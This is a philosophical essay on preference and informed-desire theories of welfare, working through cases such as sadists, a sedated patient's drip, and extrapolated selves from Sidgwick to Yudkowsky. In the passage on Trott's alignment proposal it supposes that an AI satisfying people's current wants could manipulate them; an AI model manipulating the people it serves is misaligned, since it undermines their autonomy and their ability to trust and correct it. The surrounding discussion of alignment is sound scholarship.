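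This saves the preference theory of welfare, but it doesn't help the benefactor who was trying not to impose his will. If he sees her longing for the slice and gives it to her, he improves her welfare by overriding her decision.

Another difficulty is that a compromise that counts unselfish wants can leave people worse off for being fair. Sobel takes an example from Gibbard in which Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if it would otherwise go to waste, but since Iago wants some, she thinks it fair to split it evenly. A compromise halfway between their requests gives her a quarter. If she accepts this as the moral answer and asks for a quarter, the same rule gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, until Iago has nearly all the cake.

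Sobel's remedy is to tell people how their answers will be used. Desdemona thought she was saying how the cake should be divided, but her answer was going to be balanced against Iago's. Once she understands this, she asks for the whole cake, and the compromise gives her the half she originally wanted. Under Sobel's autonomy principle, people who put their moral weight behind a rain forest, or anything else they care about, must likewise know how that weight will be combined with everyone else's. He insists that Desdemona's new answer is honest. But a greedier person would give the same answer, and Sobel accepts that people could exploit the principle by voting strategically.

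### Remote and trivial wants

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, then forgets about him. Much later, the stranger is cured. If every satisfied preference improves a person's life, the cure is good for Parfit. He finds this implausible.

His example combines a wish he no longer has with an event he never hears about. If he had kept hoping for a cure every day, it would be harder to say that the cure meant nothing to him, though it still doesn't seem to make his own life better. The best reply is to concede that the cure isn't good for him, but say that because he wanted it, somebody who could bring it about would have a reason to do so on his behalf. That works as an account of how to treat people, but a preference utilitarian who claims to be maximising welfare can't use it without counting something he admits isn't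 welfare.

Carlsmith imagines a man who wants a faraway box that he will never see to contain an even number of tennis balls. When Carlsmith pictures the man hoping, praying and weeping over it, Carlsmith is quite happy to add a ball to make the number even. He is almost as sympathetic to a man who would rather count the blades of grass in his backyard, over and over, than do anything else, though the counting gives him no pleasure. Carlsmith says that people are into all kinds of things, and that much of what he likes would look silly to aliens.

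This is persuasive as long as the favour takes little effort. When helping one person means not helping another, it is less clear that the strength of a want should decide who gets help. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that a man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that this doesn't give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help with food. On this view, the strength of his claim depends on the kind of interest at stake, and not just on how much he cares about it. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, rejects the argument in a dispute over whether to help people with cash or with goods in kind. Scanlon thinks we do judge claims by objective standards, but he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

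An objective-list utilitarian can agree with Scanlon by including nutrition on the list but not monuments, while a preference utilitarian has to help the man build his monument if he wants it badly enough. So the appeal to tolerance answers the charge that strange wants are worthless, but it doesn't show that they deserve as much help as equally strong ordinary ones.

If a person's welfare is the sum of their satisfied wants, we can also benefit people by giving them new wants that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagines someone who injects you with an addictive drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you have a strong desire for another dose, which you satisfy at once, and neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. Your total of satisfied desires goes up every day. In a similar case, which Heathwood borrows from Fred Feldman, Lois overhears someone at a museum say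 how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She immediately forms a desire not to be eaten by one, and she would pay almost anything to satisfy it. The desire is satisfied, but her day is no better than if she had never heard the remark.

Heathwood again appeals to genuine attraction. Lois knows that no dinosaur is coming and can't get excited about its absence, so she gets no benefit from it. An addict who takes the drug mechanically gets no benefit either. But if he loves the drug and it does him no harm, Heathwood thinks the injection benefited him, much as introducing him to a new hobby would have, even if he wishes he had never acquired the habit. This account works well for Lois but is less convincing for an addict who enjoys the drug and resents having been made an addict. The endorsement test gives a more natural answer in his case, because he would say no to the injection.

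### Sadists and unconscious machines

Suppose that a vast number of sadists are scattered across the universe, and each of them wants there to be suffering in one patch of desert that none of them will ever see. If the victim's preference not to suffer has strength v, and each of n sadists has a preference of strength s, the sum favours torture whenever

n × s > v

The greater strength of the victim's preference only raises the number of sadists needed to outweigh it. If it is a thousand times as strong as each sadist's, 1,001 sadists are enough.

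A hedonistic utilitarian can easily explain why hurting the victim is wrong in this case. The sadists never find out, so they get no pleasure from it, and only the victim's pain counts. If they watched on camera, their pleasure would count too, and enough of it would outweigh the pain.

Harsanyi, a preference utilitarian, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Heathwood observes that it isn't clear whether Harsanyi thought satisfying such preferences does nothing for the person who has them, or benefits that person but should not count in the social total. Carlsmith objects to the exclusion either way, because the point of satisfying everyone's preferences was to stop imposing one's own will, and sadists have preferences too. He argues that, in the abstract, their case looks exactly like that of a crowd of paperclip enthusiasts who want the desert turned into paperclips,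 against the wishes of a conservationist who wants it left as sand.

Excluding the sadists' preferences gives the right answer, but it requires judging which preferences should count, and the pure form of the theory was supposed to avoid that. The reply therefore succeeds only for a preference utilitarian who accepts making such judgments.

A different worry is that things without minds might have preferences. Carlsmith's example is Clippy, an imaginary AI system from discussions of AI risk that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He would happily make a few paperclips for a conscious Clippy that lay awake imagining them. If Clippy is only an unconscious mobile factory running sophisticated software, he soon loses sympathy. Yet he finds it hard to say why consciousness should matter if a preference can be satisfied without anybody feeling anything.

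The blogger niplav (2023) points out that if behaviour alone is enough for having preferences, every physical system has them, and any system at rest has apparently satisfied them. Evolution behaves a little like an agent that wants more DNA, but nobody feels obliged to mass-produce DNA to satisfy it. Oesterheld's formula faces the same problem, since it doesn't require the structures it counts to be conscious. Even human behaviour is a poor guide to preferences on its own, because, as niplav notes, unless we assume that people sometimes choose irrationally, we could interpret everyone as perfectly fulfilling their preferences at every moment.

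Heathwood describes a being that plays excellent chess and always tries to win, but doesn't care whether it wins. He compares it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and concludes that winning does the being no good. On his view, the paperclip factory has no preferences of the kind that matter, because nothing appeals to it.

This reply largely succeeds. It makes which wants count depend partly on feelings, though whether a want is satisfied does not. That combination is less odd than it sounds, since a will is valid only if its author was of sound mind, yet executors can carry it out after he is dead. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, anyone who doubts that consciousness is a deep or well-defined property will have trouble deciding which wants count.

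### Attempts to count only some wants

Many preference theorists respond to these cases by restricting which preferences count towards welfare. The simplest proposal is to exclude moral preferences. Sobel replies that he might come to want the greatest possible welfare for everyone called David. This would hardly be a moral preference, but satisfying it would not improve his own life. People also care about their teams, countries and university departments in ways that are neither moral nor self-interested.

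Overvold counted a desire toward a person's good only if what she wants couldn't exist at any time when she didn't. Wanting her spouse to be happy seems to pass, because a person has to exist to have a spouse. So he added that she must want it because it essentially involves her. This excludes her wish that her spouse simply be happy but keeps her wish to be there to see it. For mixed desires, one can ask how much more it matters to her to cause or witness the happiness than for it to happen at all.

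Sobel thinks that counting only self-regarding desires lets in too much and leaves out too much. The rule counts a person's determination to keep her own promises, or never to kill, because she is essentially involved in what she wants, even though she isn't seeking her own advantage. It excludes her wish that her estate be well managed after her death, which may have some connection with her own good. Heathwood thinks the restriction goes against the spirit of the theory. If a fan wants more than anything for her team to win tonight, and it does, then things went well for her in at least that respect.

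Another proposal is to count only wants whose satisfaction the person is aware of. The philosopher L. W. Sumner adds a requirement of this sort, while conceding that many people think events after their death can affect their welfare. The requirement excludes the cured stranger, the tennis balls and the unseen desert, but it also excludes the parent's hopes for her children after her death and the coma patient's objection to losing her eyebrows, which was supposed to show the advantage of preferences over pleasure. It still counts the wants of sadists who watch their victims suffer.

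Even a perfect restriction on which wants count would leave a gap between helping someone and doing what she asks. Suppose she cares most about a want that the theory excludes. If a benefactor can satisfy either that want or one that counts, but not both, then under the theory he should satisfy the one she cares about less. If only self-regarding wants count, he should give Carlsmith the cruise rather than the utopia. The same is true if the only wants that count are those whose satisfaction Carlsmith will be aware of, since he will never see the utopia. Under Heathwood's later theory, Carlsmith should get the utopia if it genuinely excites him, but the cruise if he asks for the utopia out of a cool sense of duty.

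The gap can also arise when a theory doesn't restrict which desires count. Heathwood's 2011 theory counted every desire but still ranked the father's long life above the one he chose, because it compared the desire satisfaction in each life and gave no special weight to his judgment of each life as a whole.

Some philosophers still defend preference theories, including Fumagalli in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. A related view treats people's preferences only as evidence of what is good for them, and holds that this evidence is reliable when they are good judges of their own good. This view explains why asking people what they want is usually a sensible way to help them, but not why one should help bring about Carlsmith's utopia, since he wasn't giving an opinion about his own good when he asked for it.

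Restrictions that people choose for themselves avoid this problem. A mountaineer may want to reach the summit and also want nobody to help her. Under Sobel's autonomy principle, she can leave her desire to reach the summit out of what she asks of others, even though reaching it would make her life go better. She then decides what others do for her sake, but we can no longer say that they are maximising her welfare.

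### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith decides he is not a preference utilitarian, both for these reasons and because the theory has strange implications for creating new agents. He accepts that even altruists will impose their will to some extent. They have an idea of what a flourishing life is like and offer it to others. They don't force it on people who don't want it, but they may give more attention to those who do. Carlsmith admits that this is less impartial than he had hoped, and calls it his best guess. He would still do a lot to help people on their own terms, and would generally give Billy the Xbox. He also expects fewer conflicts in practice than in thought experiments, because most people want others to save lives and cure diseases.

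In a later essay on how humans and AI systems with different values should treat each other, Carlsmith still rejects pure preference utilitarianism but gives other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone, even though a utilitarian could find much better uses for the backyards. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within their own sphere.

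On this idea, we can discount the sadists' preferences because they want to decide what happens to somebody else's body, which is a better reason than disliking them. We can also discount the preference of the neighbour who objected to Sunday skiing. But Bob's wish about Sally's pleasure also concerns someone else's life, and it seems harmless because Sally agrees with it. So whether a preference meddles must depend not only on whose life it is about, but also on whether that person objects and on what properly belongs to her. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled this. He wonders whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who prefer staples.

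### The same objections without a sum

The father in Overvold's example is no problem for an endorsement test that doesn't add up the strengths of people's answers. Such a test can record that he approved of his sacrifice without implying that he gained from it, though his sons might well have disapproved.

The sadists still pose a problem, but which problem depends on how one combines the answers. In a majority vote, two sadists outvote one victim, which is worse than adding, where it took 1,001 sadists to outweigh her. If everyone has a veto, the victim can stop any number of sadists. But if someone is already suffering in the desert, any one of the sadists can veto her rescue. A defender of vetoes therefore has to say which refusals count, and will probably need something like Carlsmith's boundaries to do so.

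Trivial wants can also do more harm when each person has a veto than when everyone's wants are added up. The man who counts blades of grass could block a hospital because the builders would have to dig up a lawn. We would then have to decide which objections are serious enough to stop an act, which is a version of Scanlon's question about the monument.

People can have preferences about things they will never see, which raises the question of whom an act affects. If adding a tennis ball to a box affects a man who cares what is in the box but will never see it, almost any act might need the approval of strangers on the other side of the world. If it doesn't affect him, it is hard to explain why parents should have any say in what happens to their children after the parents die.

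Asking for approval also doesn't settle whether an unconscious machine's answer should count. An engineer could program a paperclip factory to print "no" whenever anyone proposed closing it, and anyone applying the test would need some other reason to ignore the answer.

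## Constructing a well-informed version of a person

Preference utilitarians and defenders of the endorsement test often appeal to what someone would say if she knew better, so both need an account of this better-informed person. Mistakes about how to get what one wants are the easiest to correct. Greaves and Lederman imagine Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and believes he must leave home at 6. He would rather stay home longer, and leaving at 6.30 would get him there in time. He prefers to leave at 6 only because he is wrong about how long the journey takes.

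A friend can correct Ahmed by telling him one fact, the right journey time. He still wants to catch the train and to spend as long as possible at home, so he will now want to leave at 6.30. Anyone else with the same goals would change their mind in the same way, so the friend doesn't need to know much about Ahmed.

Ends are harder to correct. Heathwood describes a man who craves cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so he has made no mistake about means. He would probably stop wanting it if he knew, but that is a prediction about his psychology, and some people go on craving food that makes them ill. The philosopher James Griffin gives the example of caviar, which he hasn't acquired a taste for. He might want it if he fully appreciated it, but to find out we would need a model of how his palate would develop, as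 well as facts about caviar.

Heathwood thinks a preference theory of welfare can do without a model of the well-informed person. Suppose a man wants to eat a pie, unaware that he is allergic to it. Eating it is good for him in itself, because he wants it, but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires. This holds even if he would still want the pie after learning about the allergy. But this reply only helps a theory that adds up satisfied desires. The endorsement test relies on his judgment of the act of handing him the pie, which depends on what he knows, so somebody has to decide which version of him to ask.

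One might consult a wise friend instead of an improved version of a person. According to Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, the improved version appeals because its motivations are still the person's own, however unlikely the circumstances in which she would have them.

### Choosing with full knowledge

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick ties a person's good to what he would desire if he thought he could get it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's view that whatever a man desires, he calls good. But people desire things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick explains that they foresee the consequences without feeling them in advance. A thing can also disappoint once we have it, whatever its consequences.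 Sidgwick includes the condition that the person thinks he could get the thing because prudent people suppress their desires for what is out of reach, such as perfect health, without considering it any less good.

This definition covers single things, but choosing a good thing can still be a mistake because of what comes with it. Sidgwick therefore considers a wider definition, on which a person's future good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and fully realised them in imagination. Sidgwick denies that a lack of later regret proves that someone chose well, because some conduct changes people until they prefer a lesser good to a greater one. He thinks it is even worse if a man never gets over this and dies like a contented pig. He therefore has the person judge all the possible lives by what he desires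 now, before living any of them.

Sidgwick's construction changes what a person knows and how vividly he imagines it, but keeps his present tendencies to desire. His good is what he would then want and seek. Sidgwick points out that this definition involves only facts about what someone would desire, not a value judgement. He found it intelligible but preferred a version in which the person's desires are also in harmony with reason. Someone who wants to explain a person's good purely by that person's preferences can't adopt this version without explaining what reason requires.

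John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passages that Heathwood quotes, the person considers what carrying out each plan would be like, given all the relevant facts, and chooses the one that would best realise "his more fundamental desires". Rawls therefore changes a person's knowledge but holds her fundamental desires fixed. This makes the informed version less likely to be effectively a different person, but somebody has to decide which desires are fundamental. The unconscious patient's wish to live presumably is. Her dislike of needles might be a passing aversion, or part of a lifelong conviction that nobody should interfere with her body. Greaves and Lederman report that theorists disagree about whether fundamental values must stay fixed. Some let them change, provided the person really would have the new values under the improved conditions.

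Richard Brandt, writing in 1979, exempted no desires from scrutiny. Murphy (1999) quotes his proposal that a desire is rational if it would survive, or result from, "cognitive psychotherapy", the whole process of confronting desires with relevant information, which the person must judge clearly and repeatedly. A desire that can't survive this process is irrational. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

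Suppose the patient is afraid of needles because a nurse once held her down for an injection when she was four. If she went over the facts about modern needles often and vividly enough, she might lose her fear, and Brandt would then say it had been irrational all along. If the fear survived, it would be rational, however odd it looked to other people. Brandt holds fixed only how her desires respond to facts, so whether her fear counts is an empirical question about her. The doctor cannot test this while she is unconscious.

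Harsanyi wanted to base ethics on people's true preferences. In his 1982 definition, which crazy88 and a co-author quote in a post on the forum LessWrong, these are what someone would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned carefully, and were in the best frame of mind for choosing rationally. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and lacks a relevant fact. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron makes the same kind of mistake as Ahmed and asks for drug B because he thinks it is the best. He actually prefers B, though his informed preference is for A.

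Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste people talk themselves into because they think it is sophisticated. More facts wouldn't necessarily remove either. But he accepts unusual preferences if the person has thought them through. He cites Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A doctor using Harsanyi's model would have to decide whether the patient's avoidance of needles was more like Freud's refusal or the hand-washing, and learning about needles wouldn't help him decide.

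Harsanyi also requires less knowledge of the future than Sidgwick does. Since nobody can really predict it, he gives the person a list of likely scenarios with reasonable probabilities. Suppose the patient will die next week of a complication that no one could predict or prevent. Sidgwick's version of her would foresee this and might well refuse the drip, which would only make her last week more unpleasant. Harsanyi's version would accept it, because as far as anyone can tell it will save her life.

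More knowledge doesn't necessarily make people's desires more respectable. Heathwood sees no reason why someone who really understood the alternatives must stop wanting to spend his life counting blades of grass. He reports a suspicion that people who claim otherwise are quietly removing desires for things they already think worthless. Greaves and Lederman rule out removing desires for that reason, since a theory that did so would be relying on some other account of what is good for people.

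### Asking for advice

All these constructions use what the informed person wants as a guide to what is good for the actual person, and this guide is sometimes wrong. In crazy88's example, someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts. The fully informed version of her already knows, so she has no wish to look it up. If only what the informed version wants is good for the actual person, looking up the time does the actual person no good. Similarly, giving Griffin caviar would count as doing him a favour, even though he would dislike it.

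The same mistake could be dangerous on the ward. The doctor might test the patient for an allergy to an antibiotic before giving it to her. A fully informed version of her already knows whether she is allergic, so that version doesn't want the test. If the doctor does what that version wants, he will skip the test even though he doesn't know whether she is allergic.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, reasons faultlessly about means, and has complete information about his own body, mind, history and surroundings. He calls this version A+. The earlier constructions would ask what A+ wants, but Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. This solves the problem because A+ can want A to look for more information even though A+ has no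 use for any himself.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make that worse. Lonnie-Plus, his well-informed version, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and what would happen if Lonnie went without them, and he would want Lonnie to drink them. We are asking what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, whatever his own tastes have become.

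*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) calls this construction the advice model. It works only if the advisor, A+, treats A's ignorance as one of A's circumstances. Since A+ can't tell A that the film starts at eight, he should want A to look it up. Likewise, the informed patient can't tell the ward that she isn't allergic, so she should want the doctor to test her actual self, even though she knows the result.

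Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus approves of the fluids in response to those facts, and his approval isn't what makes them good. Railton compares him with a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and gives some event in a sample of uranium a one-in-five chance. The physics makes that the chance, not her judgement. This helps a doctor, who can study the facts about his patient directly without imagining what a perfected version of her would say. It is less helpful to a defender of the endorsement test, who wants the patient's verdict itself to matter, because on Railton's account the informed patient's verdict is only a sign of what is good for her.

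He also admits that the procedure may change what it measures. Someone who has just become all-knowing may be unable to set aside his new desires when he thinks about his old self, much as asking people about their preferences tends to change their answers.

Shemmer objects that the model doesn't specify what standard the advisor should use. The informed self might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, merely because he perversely wants to see his actual self suffer. Heathwood similarly imagines that Griffin's informed self might despise his poor taste and want him to have the caviar anyway. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would exclude such cases, but it would make the theory circular, because a benevolent advisor is one who wants what is good for the person, which is what the theory was trying to define. A defender of the endorsement test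 who isn't defining welfare can require benevolence without circularity, but the test then depends on a separate theory of welfare.

Shemmer tries another remedy, which allows the informed self to give only advice that he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He now thinks his actual self should convert too. But it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert just because he was told to, and on this reading the informed self can't justifiably want him to. Shemmer considers this the only coherent version of Railton's view, but argues that it doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by a person's welfare.

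### Extrapolating a person

In the LessWrong post, crazy88 distinguishes idealised agents from extrapolated ones. We idealise someone by stipulating what she is like, for example that she knows every logical truth. We extrapolate her by working out what the actual person would become if she went through certain changes. An extrapolated person needn't be perfect, and the result depends on the process as well as the person.

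The best-known procedure comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which describes what Yudkowsky thought an extremely powerful AI should aim for. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's "volition" is for box B. To find our volitions in harder cases, he would ask what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

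In the example of the boxes, Fred needs to know more. Thinking faster would help someone who wants to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler method if she thought about it for another week. Being more the person one wished to be can change ends as well as means. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, though he really hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. An extrapolated Fred without the hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition. He includes the condition about growing up together because people develop in company, and someone extrapolated alone in a padded cell might turn out quite differently.

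Yudkowsky therefore lets a person's values change, but tries to have them change in ways she already wants. Her wishes about her own desires guide the process, including which desires it considers, whereas Rawls fixed her fundamental desires in advance.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread means the outcome is unpredictable. Muddle means the person contradicts herself, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, the result would baffle her.

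Yudkowsky trusts an extrapolated version of a person less the further it is from the person now. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, this may be no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably is a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. He would let even a distant self warn against an act, but would demand much stronger evidence before following its positive instructions. He is stricter about a person helping a friend, who he thinks shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering for someone's own good.

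A simpler procedure is to copy one person's mind faithfully into a computer simulation, give it unlimited time and resources to think, and ask it how desirable a particular universe is. The aim is to change the mind's time and surroundings without changing the mind, but that may be impossible. A mind that has thought by itself for a million years is hardly the one we started with, and its answer could depend on how we phrased the question or what surroundings we gave it. Some minds couldn't conceive of the universe in question, so we could ask them only about the parts they could grasp.

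Oleg Trott, in *Alignment*, suggests a simpler instruction. He would tell an AI to do what a named person, as she was before AI surpassed human intelligence, would have wanted it to do after thinking carefully for a while. Trott worries that an AI trying to satisfy people's current wants could manipulate them, and it can't manipulate someone's past self. His instruction gives that past self only more time to think, and leaves the AI to work out the rest, including how long "a while" is.

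One commenter told Trott that he had reinvented Yudkowsky's proposal for a single person. Another collected objections to the whole approach, including that there is no standard way to scale up a human being, and that someone's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she comes to trust it. If so, two equally careful extrapolations of one person could produce different results. Railton, who had already seen this problem, suggested that we could turn A into A+ through a long series of small changes in belief, whose effects we can often predict. But this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called a big "if".

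The commenter who spotted the resemblance guessed that extrapolation is fairly stable at first, say for someone twice as clever thinking for ten times as long with ten times as much information. Beyond that, it may not converge on a single result, so he would stop extrapolating while the results still made sense. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky advises that when extrapolation could lead to several results, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself.

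How much these problems matter depends on what the construction is for. As crazy88 points out, a theory that defines what is good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method of finding out what is good for them only has to be accurate enough. The doctor needs a method, so it doesn't matter if the informed version of his patient has no settled view on cheesecake, as long as she has one on the drip.

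### Rating worlds and choosing acts

The simulated mind rates a universe, while Trott's named person says what to do. Yudkowsky observed in a mailing-list message that the original mathematics of expected utility deduces what someone wants from what they decide. If someone's decisions satisfy certain rules of consistency, we can summarise them by giving each outcome a number. We would therefore learn the same thing from a judge's ratings as from her advice if she were consistent, cared about acts only for their results, and had the same information in both cases.

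Few patients care about acts only for their results. Someone rating whole universes can take the doctor's behaviour into account, as Ruth could with the broken promise, but only if we describe that behaviour to her. Even then, her rating covers everything else in the universe too, including what happens to the man downstairs. She might admire a world in which that man gets the bed and still object to the doctor giving it to him without considering what she wanted. The endorsement test is meant to detect that objection, so asking her about the act is more direct.

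But a question about acts can mislead a doctor who knows less than the judge. Suppose patients like this one fall into three groups.

| | Share of patients | Fully informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drip | 60% | No drip |
| Recovers only with the drip | 30% | Drip |
| Dies with or without the drip | 10% | No drip |

A fully informed version of the patient knows which group she is in, and she accepts the needle for the drip only if the drip will save her. The doctor doesn't know her group, only that there is a 70% chance she would refuse. If he does what she would most probably choose, he withholds the drip, and her chance of dying goes up from 10% to 40%.

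Ratings avoid this. Suppose she rates recovery at 100 and death at 0, and takes off 5 for the needle. The doctor can then weight her ratings by how likely each outcome is.

Drip: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−5) = 85

No drip: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

The drip is clearly the better choice. The doctor could get the same answer by asking which act the patient would choose if she knew the percentages but not her own group. Railton's advisor would also choose the drip if she treated the ward's ignorance as part of the situation. The doctor goes wrong if he asks what an all-knowing judge would choose and then guesses her choice, because this ignores how much is at stake for the patient in each case.

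Ratings are harder to obtain than choices, though. The judge can choose an act just by comparing the options in front of her, but to rate outcomes in a way the doctor can use, she has to say how much better one is than another. If he wants to add her ratings to those of the man downstairs, he also needs the common scale again.

### Two informed versions of the same patient

Two constructions that use the same facts can still recommend different treatments. Suppose the patient will get the drip, and the doctor has to decide how long to leave it in. The infection has a 4% chance of coming back after ten days on the drip, and a 7% chance after three days on the drip followed by tablets. She will wake up on the third day, so with the longer treatment she would spend a week conscious with a needle in her arm, which terrifies her.

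On her own scale of badness, a return of the infection rates 100, and the extra week rates 5 if she is afraid of needles and 0 if she isn't. Suppose also that she would lose her fear if she went through Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. The expected badness ratings are then as follows.

| | Ten days on the drip | Three days, then tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt: what she would want without her fear | 4 | 7 |
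| Railton: what she would advise for her frightened self | 9 | 7 |

Brandt's version of the patient has lost her fear, so she chooses the ten-day drip. Railton's version may have lost it too, but she knows that the actual patient still has it, so she recommends the three-day treatment. If the fear would survive repeated exposure to the facts, Brandt's version would also take it into account, and both versions would prefer the shorter treatment.

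A follower of Brandt could reply that even a fearless person can want to spare a frightened person a bad week. That is true, but the fearless person would then be deciding what she wants for someone in a different condition from her own, which is the question Railton asks.

Yudkowsky's procedure adds a complication if the patient had always wished she were braver. Her extrapolated self would be braver and might prefer ten days for herself. But the actual patient could reasonably complain if the doctor treated her as though she were already braver. The doctor still has to work out what the braver woman would want for someone who is frightened.

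### The choices behind any model

Anyone building an informed version of the patient has to make at least six choices, and each of them can affect her treatment.

| Choice | Some of the options | What it can change for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | The whole future (Sidgwick), or present facts and reasonable expectations (Harsanyi) | Whether she refuses the drip because of a complication nobody could predict |
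| Vividness | Knowing the facts, feeling them in advance (Sidgwick), or facing them repeatedly (Brandt) | Whether her fear of needles survives |
| Reasoning time | "A while" (Trott), or as long as she likes (the simulated mind) | How closely the woman who answers resembles the one in the bed |
| Values held fixed | Her fundamental desires (Rawls), none (Brandt), or a course guided by her wishes about herself (Yudkowsky) | Whether a lifelong objection to medical interference still counts |
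| Question put | What she wants (Brandt), what she would want her actual self to want (Railton), or how desirable a world is (the simulated mind) | Whether she gets the allergy test, and how long the drip stays in |
| Stopping point | Where she would readily agree, where more thought changes nothing, or just before the answers begin to scatter | Whether the doctor may act on an answer that would baffle her |

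## Whether the well-informed version can speak for the real person

A doctor who has made all six choices still has to explain why the resulting woman's answer should count as his patient's. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published an article doubting that her answer could count as the patient's. Sobel (2009) later recalled in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that all four doubted anyone could have Sidgwick's perfect forecast of every life open to them. They were criticizing theories of what is good for a person. The endorsement test needs the informed woman's opinion of only one act, so it may escape some of their objections.

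### Knowing a life from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because nobody could compare all her possible lives. Descriptions aren't enough, since some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned from a report. The well-informed version therefore has to know each life as the person living it would. But what a life is like depends partly on that person's tastes and ignorance, and experiencing one life can damage the ability to appreciate another.

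Sobel gives the example of a person's many possible first kisses. A fully informed judge would have to know what each would be like, but after the judge has experienced several, she can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

She might try to get round this in two ways. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then she has the problem of the kisses on a larger scale, because a sheltered life is no longer sheltered if she remembers ninety-nine others. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then come to every life fresh, but she would never have two in mind at once.

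She could give a verdict at the end of each life, before forgetting it. But she may judge by different standards after a life in a convent than after a life at sea. Sobel doubts that the verdicts would agree, or that there is a principled way to merge them. If she rates the convent at 80 and the sea at 90, the numbers are no easier to compare than Ruth's and Nina's were, because her two verdicts lack the kind of common scale that utilitarians need between people.

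Restoring all her memories at the end doesn't solve the problem, since she still needs a standpoint for comparing them. Sobel adds that such a judge might go mad, or might think so little of an ordinary life that she would want the person living it to die. He also says, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limits we would have to remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

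The best reply is that the well-informed version need not be able to compare every pair of lives. Nobody has to live both lives to see that one with daily migraines is worse than the same life without them. A judge with a good memory and imagination could compare many lives that differ more than these, and declare the remaining pairs incomparable. That might even be accurate, since there may be no fact about whether life in the convent or at sea would be better for her.

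Giving this reply means abandoning the claim that informed preferences rank every possible life, which is the claim Sobel set out to refute. Shemmer also thinks Sobel's argument succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated, but not against his own version, in which the advisor may give only advice he could justify. But Sobel's argument doesn't show that informed preferences are useless for ordinary comparisons. In 2009 Sobel still thought that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

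### Different presentations of the same facts

Velleman finds a problem at an earlier stage, in how the well-informed version learns the facts. According to Velleman, Brandt expected repeated, vivid exposure to the facts to settle what to desire, choose and pursue. But people can represent the same facts in many ways, and how they represent them may affect which desires survive.

With the shorter treatment, the patient's infection has a 7% chance of returning. The doctor could tell her that it returns in 7 patients out of 100, or that it doesn't return in 93. He could show her a film of someone dying of a returned infection or going home to her children. She might choose ten days on the drip after the first film and three days after the second, although both films are true. Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't help her choose between the films, because they may be equally vivid.

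A follower of Brandt could show her both films and count only the desires she still has afterwards. But if the films affect her desires in opposite ways, her answer may depend on which one she saw last.

Another reply is that the best representation is the most accurate one. This works for experiences, because a needle feels a certain way and some ways of imagining it are closer to the truth than others. It doesn't work for a 7% risk or a future in which her children prosper after her death, because neither feels like anything.

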